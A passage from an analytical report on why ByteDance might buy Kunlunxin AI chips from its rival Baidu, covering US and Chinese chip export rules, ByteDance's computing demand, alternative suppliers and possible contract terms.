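The rules on deals with a controlling shareholder are meant to protect other shareholders, not customers. They make it harder for Baidu to buy cards too cheaply, but they would not stop Kunlunxin from supplying Baidu first during a shortage if Baidu paid full price. Baidu would also still receive about half of Kunlunxin's profit, and Kunlunxin's sales to ByteDance would still appear in Baidu's accounts. Baidu already counts Kunlunxin's sales in its AI cloud infrastructure revenue, according to 东方财富网's summary of its third-quarter results call, so a ByteDance order would increase the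 reported cloud revenue of one of ByteDance's main competitors.

Kunlunxin's share price may protect ByteDance better than the rules do. If investors had paid 51 times revenue for Kunlunxin, they would be counting on rapid growth in outside sales. News that it had let down a customer like ByteDance could then reduce its market value by far more than Baidu gained from a few thousand extra cards. Baidu, as the largest shareholder, would bear most of that loss, though it would have less to lose if the valuation were lower.

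Kunlunxin was still an unlisted subsidiary of Baidu in June. If ByteDance was considering an order then for delivery in 2026, it could rely only on its contract and its own bargaining power.

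## Why can ByteDance not simply buy Nvidia chips?

ByteDance can afford Nvidia's best chips, but it needs both the US and Chinese governments to allow the purchase. The US does not let Nvidia sell its newest data-centre chips to Chinese companies. Since 2025 China has discouraged or blocked purchases of the older, weaker chips that the US does allow. ByteDance has also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026.

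### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began restricting AI chips for China by their performance in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, and it had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 had 600-gigabyte links and was just over the arithmetic limit:

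312 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 4,992

Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the arithmetic limit, but was legal to export because its links were slow enough.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also covered some weaker chips if they packed a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. (The same package widened the controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, which affects Kunlunxin's production more than ByteDance's purchases.)

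Nvidia's answer was the H20:

148 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 2,368

For a chip as large as the H20, the export controls started at an arithmetic speed score of 2,400. The new rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 twice the bandwidth of the 80 GB A100. Its limited arithmetic speed and high bandwidth made the H20 poor for training but good for running chatbots. Kunlunxin's P800 would score 5,520, so Nvidia would need a licence to sell ByteDance a chip with the same arithmetic speed.

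### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia put the cost of the ban at $10.5 billion over six months, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026). That matches the $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship in the quarter to April 2025 plus the $8 billion it expected to lose in the following quarter.

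The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

Nvidia also designed a weaker card, the RTX PRO 6000D, with ordinary graphics memory that runs at just under 1.4 terabytes a second. On a dense model with 30 gigabytes of parameters, it could generate at most 47 tokens a second for one user, about a third of the H20's rate but enough for ordinary chat.

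BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a much better chip, the H200, available in principle in January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. It now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and read their memory at less than 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and reads at 4.8 terabytes a second. It has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20, so ByteDance could use it for training as well as inference. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify. The B200, for instance, scores about 36,000.

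To export the H200 to China, a company must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have a third party test the chips in the US, and have checks in place on customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the US, where they are subject to a 25% tariff introduced at the same time as these conditions.

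The condition on remote users would be especially awkward for ByteDance. Exporters must give BIS a list of anyone in China who will rent the chips through a cloud service, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. ByteDance could keep its H200s for its own models, but to rent them out through Volcano Engine, it would have to send the names of its cloud customers to the US government through Nvidia or whoever exported the chips.

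Washington appears to have granted licences. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Even with approval, the Chinese customer still has to get the chips into the country.

### How Beijing discouraged purchases

Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips mostly through meetings with companies and private instructions, and has not published a general ban. The public learns of these measures through unnamed sources, so it is hard to say exactly what is forbidden at any time. This approach also lets officials change course without repealing anything.

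The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025, just after Washington agreed to allow exports of the H20 to China. It asked Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips have one. In September the same regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX PRO 6000D, according to the Financial Times.

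Other parts of the government added to the pressure. In September 2025 the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law after buying the networking company Mellanox. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any already installed.

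ByteDance is a private company, so the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres would not normally cover it. But The Information reported the same month that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres. If the report was accurate and the order still stands, ByteDance could not use H200s in new data centres in China, even with an American licence.

ByteDance has good reason to obey such instructions even when they have no clear basis in law. The Cyberspace Administration also supervises what appears on Douyin and decides which chatbots may serve the Chinese public, so ignoring its instructions on chips could put ByteDance's main products at risk.

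China's policy has shifted during 2026. In mid-January, Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to admit Nvidia's H200 chips. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, on conditions that officials were still working out. In August, ServerNews, citing the technology site The Register, wrote that Beijing had vetoed any purchases by Chinese companies.

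Beijing may be trying to guarantee domestic chipmakers a market while still letting its internet companies keep up with American ones. Domestic chips can replace the H20 more easily than the H200, which would explain why officials were willing to consider exceptions for the H200. They may also have wanted something to bargain with in trade talks. No official has publicly given either reason.

### What Nvidia expects from China

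Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips before the restrictions and none by October 2025, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. Huang was campaigning against the export controls and had reason to make the loss sound complete, but Nvidia also told investors to expect no future sales there. In a 2026 quarterly report cited by ServerNews, Nvidia said it had no confidence that any imports would be allowed into China, even though Washington had lifted its ban.

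On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) also reports that the forecast excludes China.

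This seems to conflict with the October report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards. The order is about nine times the forecast's margin of error, so Nvidia cannot have left it out for being too small. Nvidia might not count some of the cards as data-centre computing, but everything outside its data-centre business brought in only $8.2 billion last quarter. More probably, Nvidia doesn't expect to deliver many of them before the quarter ends in late January 2027, or doesn't want to promise investors revenue that either government could stop.

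The orders show that the three companies still wanted Nvidia's hardware, even in a weakened form. They presumably thought they had some chance of importing it.

### Using Nvidia chips abroad

Export controls apply to shipping a chip, but for many years BIS did not treat renting one as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance, although Nvidia could not have shipped the same chips to ByteDance in Beijing.

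By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres with computing power leased from foreign operators, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market.

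*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian group YTL. When one company owns the building, another runs the chips and a third uses them, an exporter could have trouble finding out who the user will be.

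ByteDance could also have tried to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Some exporters may have taken this to mean that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies no longer needed licences.

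BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for subsidiaries predated the unenforced rule and still applied. Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson who called this a clarification of requirements in place since 2023, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes it as closing a gap that the administration had left open for a year. On BIS's account, anyone who sold chips to such a subsidiary in the meantime may have broken the law. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained in this way, or whether ByteDance obtained any.

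The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. It came out fifteen days before the Reuters story about ByteDance, Iluvatar and Kunlunxin. No source links the two, and ByteDance had probably started looking at domestic suppliers before the guidance came out.

### The rule of November 2026

Renting remained legal after the May guidance, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted it on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement applies worldwide and covers computing power supplied through intermediaries. BIS will review applications case by case rather than ban these exports.

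"Significant" means a total score of more than 12 million, on the same scale as the chip thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data centre. That is fair for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about two months. An H200 is no faster at arithmetic than an H800, so 760 H200s would need about five months for the same work. ByteDance's current models probably took much more computing than V3.

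A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several sites. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. ByteDance might be able to rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be of little use for a large training run but could be enough for inference, since each copy of a model can answer requests independently. However, moving users between sites to balance the load might make the sites "linked" and put the total over the threshold.

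The requirement can also apply after a chip has left the US. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to ByteDance in large numbers, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would be a serious penalty for a company that depends on Nvidia.

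A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. This would not help ByteDance much, because an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence to supply ByteDance with computing power above the threshold.

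The BIS licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", one of ByteDance's most important uses of AI chips. BIS says these systems, which choose what a social media user sees next, "do not pose the same national security threat". Foreign data centres could therefore apparently continue to run TikTok's recommendations on rented Nvidia chips. But the same chips can often also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need some way of knowing what ByteDance was doing with them.

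BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. Lenders quickly slowed or paused funding for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but no cancellations were reported.

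Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), so it has a lot to lose. Its government still told data centres to comply, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026). ByteDance therefore can't expect the main host country to help it resist the rule.

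### Which of ByteDance's needs are affected

The November rule threatens ByteDance's training more than its service to users in China. A developer can train a model almost anywhere, because it needs to move the training data only once and no user is waiting for a reply. It can then copy the finished model to China. Even DeepSeek's 671-gigabyte model would take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

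Distance alone would not stop ByteDance from using computers in Malaysia to answer Doubao's users, who are mostly in China. Shanghai is about 4,000 kilometres from Johor, and a signal takes about 40 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fibre. A P800 took longer than that to produce one token in Baidu's test.

Chinese data law is a bigger obstacle. A company that sends personal information about more than a million people abroad in a year must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that told ByteDance to stop ordering Nvidia's cards. Doubao has far more users than that, and their conversations contain a lot of personal information. ByteDance would also rely on cross-border cables for its most popular AI product.

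For Doubao, ByteDance mainly needs chips inside China, where both Chinese and US restrictions apply. The table shows the status of each kind of Nvidia chip in early December 2026.

| Nvidia chips | US position | Chinese position | Most useful to ByteDance for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell data-centre chips, in China | Too fast for case-by-case review | Not known | Training and inference |
| H200, in China | Case-by-case licences | Purchases reportedly approved in January, then vetoed | Training and inference |
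| H20, in China | Licence needed | Discouraged since mid-2025 | Inference |
| RTX PRO cards, in China | Nvidia designed the 6000D to stay below the limits | Orders for the 6000D reportedly stopped; ByteDance and others reportedly ordered the 5500 in October | Inference |
| Rented chips, abroad | Licence needed above the threshold since November, except for recommender systems | Limits on sending users' data abroad | Training, and serving users outside China |

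If BIS refuses most of the licences, ByteDance may have to bring some of its training back to China, where it would need more chips to run both training and Doubao. It could also use its existing Nvidia chips for training and domestic ones for more of its inference. Either change would increase its demand for chips like Kunlunxin's, but BIS has had less than three weeks to decide on applications, so it is too early to tell how strict it will be.

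### What Congress was considering in December 2026

BIS can change its rules without a vote, as it did for the H200, so members of Congress want to put some limits into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

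*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The most important of the three for ByteDance, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

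The ban would change little for ByteDance at first, since it can't buy Blackwell data-centre chips for use in China anyway. It would mainly prevent President Trump from allowing them in a trade deal, as he did with the H200. The H200 would remain available case by case. Whether ByteDance could still buy cards like the RTX PRO 5500 would depend on how the final text measured performance.

The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would give BIS explicit authority over renting chips through the cloud. The November rule already restricts much of this renting by controlling the chips that go into a data centre, but a law would make such restrictions harder to challenge in court. The large House majority also suggests that ByteDance should not count on a future administration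 to reopen the overseas route.

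## Why would ByteDance buy from a rival?

ByteDance needs more AI chips than any one Chinese company seems able to supply, and its own AI chip has reportedly fallen short of expectations. These two problems are enough to explain why it would consider Kunlunxin, even though part of the profit would go to Baidu. But this explanation is an inference, because no source gives ByteDance's reasons for considering Kunlunxin in particular. The published reasons are about other suppliers or domestic chips in general.

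### Doubao's demand and ByteDance's budget

The Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, attributed the growth mainly to AI video and AI agents. By June the figure was 180 trillion, more than ten times that of a year before, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). These are ByteDance's own counts, which include tokens used by Volcano Engine's business customers as well as by people using the chatbot.

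ByteDance added about 60 trillion daily tokens in each of the two quarters, although percentage growth slowed in the second. Unless its models or software became more efficient, it needed about as many extra chips in the second quarter as in the first.

Baidu's test of the P800 gives a very rough idea of how many chips this takes. In that test one card processed about 4,100 tokens of input a second or wrote about 1,006 tokens of answers. If nine-tenths of Doubao's tokens were input (an invented share) and its models ran at the same speeds, the average load in June would have needed:

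180 trillion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 2.08 billion tokens a second

1.88 billion ÷ 4,100 = about 457,000 cards for input

0.21 billion ÷ 1,006 = about 207,000 cards for answers

The total of roughly 660,000 cards is almost six times what Kunlunxin shipped in 2025. The real number could be much lower, because operators can reuse earlier computation when text repeats, or much higher, because ByteDance needs capacity for busy hours and video models may need more computing per token. Either way, 50,000 cards would help ByteDance but not change its position much.

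ByteDance's spending plans have also grown quickly. In December 2025 its preliminary budget for 2026 was 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), including about 85 billion yuan for AI processors, according to investingLive's *ByteDance plans $23bn AI spending push for 2026* (2025). By early May 2026 the plan had risen to more than 200 billion yuan, according to two people cited in Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). One of them said rising memory prices were part of the reason, so some of the extra money would pay for more expensive chips rather than additional ones.

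Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion that year and would pay for much of it from its roughly $50 billion of 2025 profit. In August it was still considering that figure and had talked about $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions held up, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). No report appears to confirm that ByteDance settled on $70 billion. The total would probably exclude the Nvidia chips it leases abroad, since companies usually record such leases as operating costs, as EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* points out.

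ByteDance can also borrow cheaply. Banks offered more than $30 billion for a loan that grew from $20 billion to $29.6 billion, at a lower margin than on ByteDance's last loan (Dina, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, 2026). It has plenty of data-centre space too. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, most of it rented from other operators (cited in ServerNews, *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*, 2026).

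Chips are in short supply. At Kunlunxin's average price of roughly 30,000 yuan, even ByteDance's original 85 billion yuan would buy 2.8 million cards, while all Chinese makers together shipped 1.65 million in 2025. Many AI chips cost far more, so ByteDance would not actually be looking for 2.8 million, but with this much to spend it has reason to talk to almost anyone with a usable chip.

### The other suppliers

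The table compares ByteDance's options. The shipment figures are for 2025, and a dash means that no price is public.

| Supplier | Availability | Suitable for | Price per chip or card | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 cards | Large training clusters | — | Already a very large supplier; competes in the cloud |
| Cambricon | About as many as Kunlunxin | More demanding inference | — | No large competing business |
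| Iluvatar CoreX | 45,000 cards | High-volume inference | About 12,000 yuan (Huatai's estimate) | No large competing business |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 cards; 2026 reportedly sold out | Training and inference | About 30,000 yuan (rough average from revenue) | Competes in chatbots, advertising and the cloud |
| Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads, Enflame | Smaller than Huawei and Cambricon | Probably inference | — | No large competing business |
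| ByteDance's own chip | Reported target of 100,000 in 2026 | Inference | Design and manufacturing costs | Relies on outside factories |
| Qualcomm | "Millions" of custom chips reported | Inference for AI agents | — | Relies on US policy |

Huawei is the biggest domestic option. ByteDance reportedly planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend* (2025). That would be nearly half of ByteDance's original budget for AI processors. Huawei also competes with ByteDance in cloud computing, so if the report is right, ByteDance had already accepted one rival as a major supplier before it considered Baidu.

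The obvious way to avoid helping Baidu would be to buy more from Cambricon, whose chips ByteDance's engineers already use to run models. But other companies want those chips too, and ByteDance would depend more on a fairly small supplier.

Iluvatar's chips are much cheaper than Kunlunxin's. On purchase price alone, a Kunlunxin card would have to do about two and a half times the work of an Iluvatar card to be as good a deal, though this comparison is unfair to Kunlunxin because its average price includes servers and software. Kunlunxin's P800 is probably the more powerful chip, but no public test compares the two on the same AI model.

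Buying from the smaller chipmakers would give ByteDance more software work for a modest number of chips from each. Liu reports that several of them have been trying to win ByteDance's business, so ByteDance can probably get good prices by making them compete.

Alibaba is a closer comparison with Baidu. Its chip subsidiary, T-Head, unveiled a new chip for training and inference in September (Wu, 2026, *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*). Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market is about twice ByteDance's, while Baidu's is a little over half of ByteDance's. If ByteDance has to buy chips from a competitor, Baidu is therefore the less dangerous one to help. This is an inference, and no report appears to name T-Head as a possible supplier to ByteDance.

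Li Yuxuan of ModelBest told Lv and Chen that Chinese chips had become usable for inference, which he said places lower demands than training on a chip's memory bandwidth, its links to other chips and its software. He is probably right about the links and the software, but the claim about memory bandwidth is more doubtful because a chatbot's speed depends heavily on it.

Beyond inference, ByteDance has also pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips and wants to use what it learned for larger training runs on the next generation, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). Its engineers therefore have some experience moving difficult work off Nvidia's hardware, which should make them less wary of another unfamiliar chip.

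### ByteDance's own chip and Qualcomm

ByteDance's best alternative would be a good chip of its own. With one, it wouldn't have to pay another chip designer's profit margin or tell a competitor about its plans.

ByteDance began building an AI chip team in 2019 and modelled its design on the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google originally developed for its own data centres. The finished design went to a factory in 2026, a step called tape-out, but the chip performed below expectations and the team is now working on a successor, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost. Shi Yunfeng, who leads the team, is handing over to others.

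In an earlier, more optimistic account, *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, 鲍 reported that ByteDance had more than 500 people working on AI chips, planned to make at least 100,000 inference chips in 2026 and might later make 350,000. 鲍 also reported that several of ByteDance's designs had worked at the first attempt. Both accounts could be right, because a chip can work at the first attempt and still be too slow. But if the LatePost report is accurate, ByteDance has less reason to build the first version in large numbers and more reason to buy from other companies until the second is ready.

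Even with a finished design, ByteDance would also have to compete with Huawei and the chip designer Hygon for packaging substrates, the small, dense boards that connect a chip to its card. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that ByteDance is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That is more than its original 2026 budget for complete AI processors, so the figure calls for caution, but it suggests that ByteDance expects to make a very large number of chips.

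Reports about Qualcomm, the American company best known for smartphone chips, have mixed up several projects. In July, *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an AI accelerator and said Qualcomm was helping ByteDance secure factory capacity. The story seems to come from a South China Morning Post report published eight days earlier, which described the chip as a central processing unit (CPU). *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) cites people familiar with the project who expected mass production in the second half of 2027.

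A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a server and coordinates its other chips. ByteDance needs many CPUs, especially for AI agents, but they do not replace the accelerators that run a large model. Qualcomm's help with this CPU would therefore do little to reduce ByteDance's need for Kunlunxin's accelerators.

In May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance would obtain millions of custom AI chips from Qualcomm for its agent software. A separate source said Qualcomm was also helping ByteDance get a design it had already finished through production, according to Quartz (2026). In June, four people told Reuters that the two companies were discussing custom chip design but had signed nothing, and one of them said the talks were about chips for processing video (The Next Web, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, 2026).

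If Qualcomm delivers millions of inference chips, ByteDance will hardly need a small order from Baidu. But Qualcomm's chips would have to stay below the US performance limits, which Washington could lower. They also wouldn't count as domestic, so they wouldn't help satisfy Beijing. ByteDance could not have relied on them in June, when it was considering Kunlunxin.

### The case for Kunlunxin

The table separates the motives that sources have reported from those that are only inferred.

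| Possible motive | Where it comes from | What it was said about |
|---|---|---|
| More computing for Doubao | Reuters' sources and DIGITIMES | Iluvatar in Reuters; both suppliers in DIGITIMES |
| Loss of Nvidia's H20 chips | A Chinese report relayed by TechNode | Huawei |
| Less geopolitical risk, and Beijing's call to buy domestic | Feng | Domestic chips in general |
| Security of supply, bargaining power and lower costs | Li Yuxuan, an outsider | Large internet companies in general |
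| Experience at another internet company | Inference | Kunlunxin |
| Baidu is a weaker rival than Alibaba | Inference | Kunlunxin |

DIGITIMES comes closest to stating why ByteDance would buy from Kunlunxin, linking its interest in both suppliers to Doubao's rising demand. That explains why ByteDance wants more inference chips, but not why it would choose Kunlunxin, since Cambricon or Iluvatar could meet the same need.

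Scarcity is the simplest reason for ByteDance to add Kunlunxin as a supplier. If ByteDance can't get enough chips from the suppliers it prefers, it has to buy from a rival or go without. This argument was weaker for 2026, because Kunlunxin's reported orders already filled its schedule to the end of the year. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, had also said in May that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of 2026, according to The Standard. A buyer who believed him could have waited a few months, although other buyers would have been waiting for the same chips.

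Another supplier would also help ByteDance to bargain. Suppose it orders 50,000 Kunlunxin cards for about 1.5 billion yuan and uses them to win a discount on its planned purchases from Huawei. The order would pay for itself if the discount reached:

1.5 billion ÷ 40 billion = 3.75%

ByteDance would then effectively get the cards for free. A discount of that size is plausible in ordinary business, but Huawei would give it only if it believed that ByteDance could move the work elsewhere. ByteDance reportedly uses Huawei's chips for training, and nobody outside Baidu's group is known to have trained a very large model on the P800. A threat to switch would therefore be more credible to Cambricon and Iluvatar, whose chips do work that the P800 can clearly do.

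Unlike most of the other suppliers, Kunlunxin has an owner much like ByteDance. Baidu's engineers will have seen many of the faults that appear only when thousands of cards run day and night under uneven traffic. Iluvatar, by contrast, had sold mainly to government projects. ByteDance would still have to test whether it would benefit from this experience, because Baidu tuned the chips for its own models.

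### Objections, and the terms that could answer them

ByteDance would be giving money to a competitor. On a 1.5 billion yuan order, the invented 40% margin used earlier would bring Baidu about 346 million yuan before tax and overheads. That amount is a quarter of Baidu's net profit for the third quarter of 2026, though ByteDance earns it in about half a day.

The order would also make Baidu's own chips cheaper. If a new chip cost 1 billion yuan to design (again an invented figure), the design would add about 8,600 yuan to the cost of each card in a run of 116,000. With another 50,000 cards, it would add about 6,000. Baidu would save the difference on every card it used for Ernie.

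No contract can prevent this, because it is one reason Kunlunxin would want the order. ByteDance can only ask for a share of the gain. A 10% discount would cut the profit in the example from 600 million yuan to 450 million. A clause guaranteeing ByteDance the lowest price any outside customer gets would keep it from paying more than Tencent, if Tencent is a customer.

Volcano Engine announces Doubao's total token use, so Baidu already knows roughly how fast demand is growing. The objection about secrecy is therefore partly overstated, but an order and the tuning work would also give Baidu advance notice of ByteDance's plans and unreleased models.

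ByteDance could require Kunlunxin to use a separate support team, bar it from passing information to Baidu and insist on outside audits. It could also run the cards in its own data centres with no connection to Kunlunxin, and have its own engineers write the sensitive operators. Buying through a server maker that combines several customers' orders would partly hide how many cards ByteDance buys. But Baidu controls Kunlunxin, and Baidu's executives would expect to hear about the largest orders. The technical measures are more reliable than Kunlunxin's promises because ByteDance can check them.

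ByteDance could avoid the problem almost completely, for example by keeping Doubao on other chips and using Kunlunxin's for open models that Volcano Engine's customers want, such as DeepSeek's. Kunlunxin can already tune those models without learning about ByteDance's research, and ByteDance could use the chips this freed up for Doubao. No source reports that ByteDance has considered this.

Baidu's ability to serve itself first is a harder problem. As an invented example, suppose Kunlunxin promised 100,000 cards to Baidu, 50,000 to ByteDance and 50,000 to everyone else, but could make only 150,000. If Baidu took its full share and the others split the rest equally, ByteDance would get 25,000. If every customer, including Baidu, took the same 25% cut, ByteDance would get 37,500.

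A contract could require equal cuts, with an auditor to check how many cards Baidu received. It could also fix delivery dates and set penalties, but the penalties would have to be large. At the invented rent of 1,000 yuan a month used earlier for Baidu's GPU cloud, Baidu would earn 12,000 yuan by keeping a card for a year, so a penalty of 3,000 yuan would not discourage it much. Money would also be poor compensation for ByteDance if Doubao had slowed down in the meantime.

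Cards that ByteDance has already received are safer, since Baidu can't take them back, but ByteDance would still depend on Kunlunxin for repairs and software updates. It could buy spare cards at the start and ask Kunlunxin to deposit its source code with a third party, which would release the code to ByteDance if support stopped. Renting the chips from Baidu's cloud would give ByteDance none of this protection.

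Any new supplier would require ByteDance to support another software system, so this cost has little to do with Baidu being a rival. If ByteDance needed 50 engineers at 1 million yuan a year each (invented figures), the work would cost 50 million yuan a year. That is about 3% of the price of 50,000 cards, but more than three times the price of 500. ByteDance could limit the work by running only one or two stable models on the chips. A contract could oblige Kunlunxin to support new models within a set time, but ByteDance would then face the earlier problem of showing those models to Kunlunxin.

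For an order of tens of thousands of cards, the price and the software seem manageable. The main risk is that Baidu would supply itself first in a shortage. ByteDance can accept that risk if it buys only a small share of its chips from Kunlunxin and never relies on the next delivery.

### Google's sales to its AI competitors

Google has gone much further than Baidu in selling AI chips to competitors. It long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out through its cloud. By July 2026 it had also begun selling them for use at customers' own sites, while keeping most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*).

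The largest known customer is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares in the US, showed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it gains from Anthropic's success in a way that Baidu would not gain from ByteDance's.

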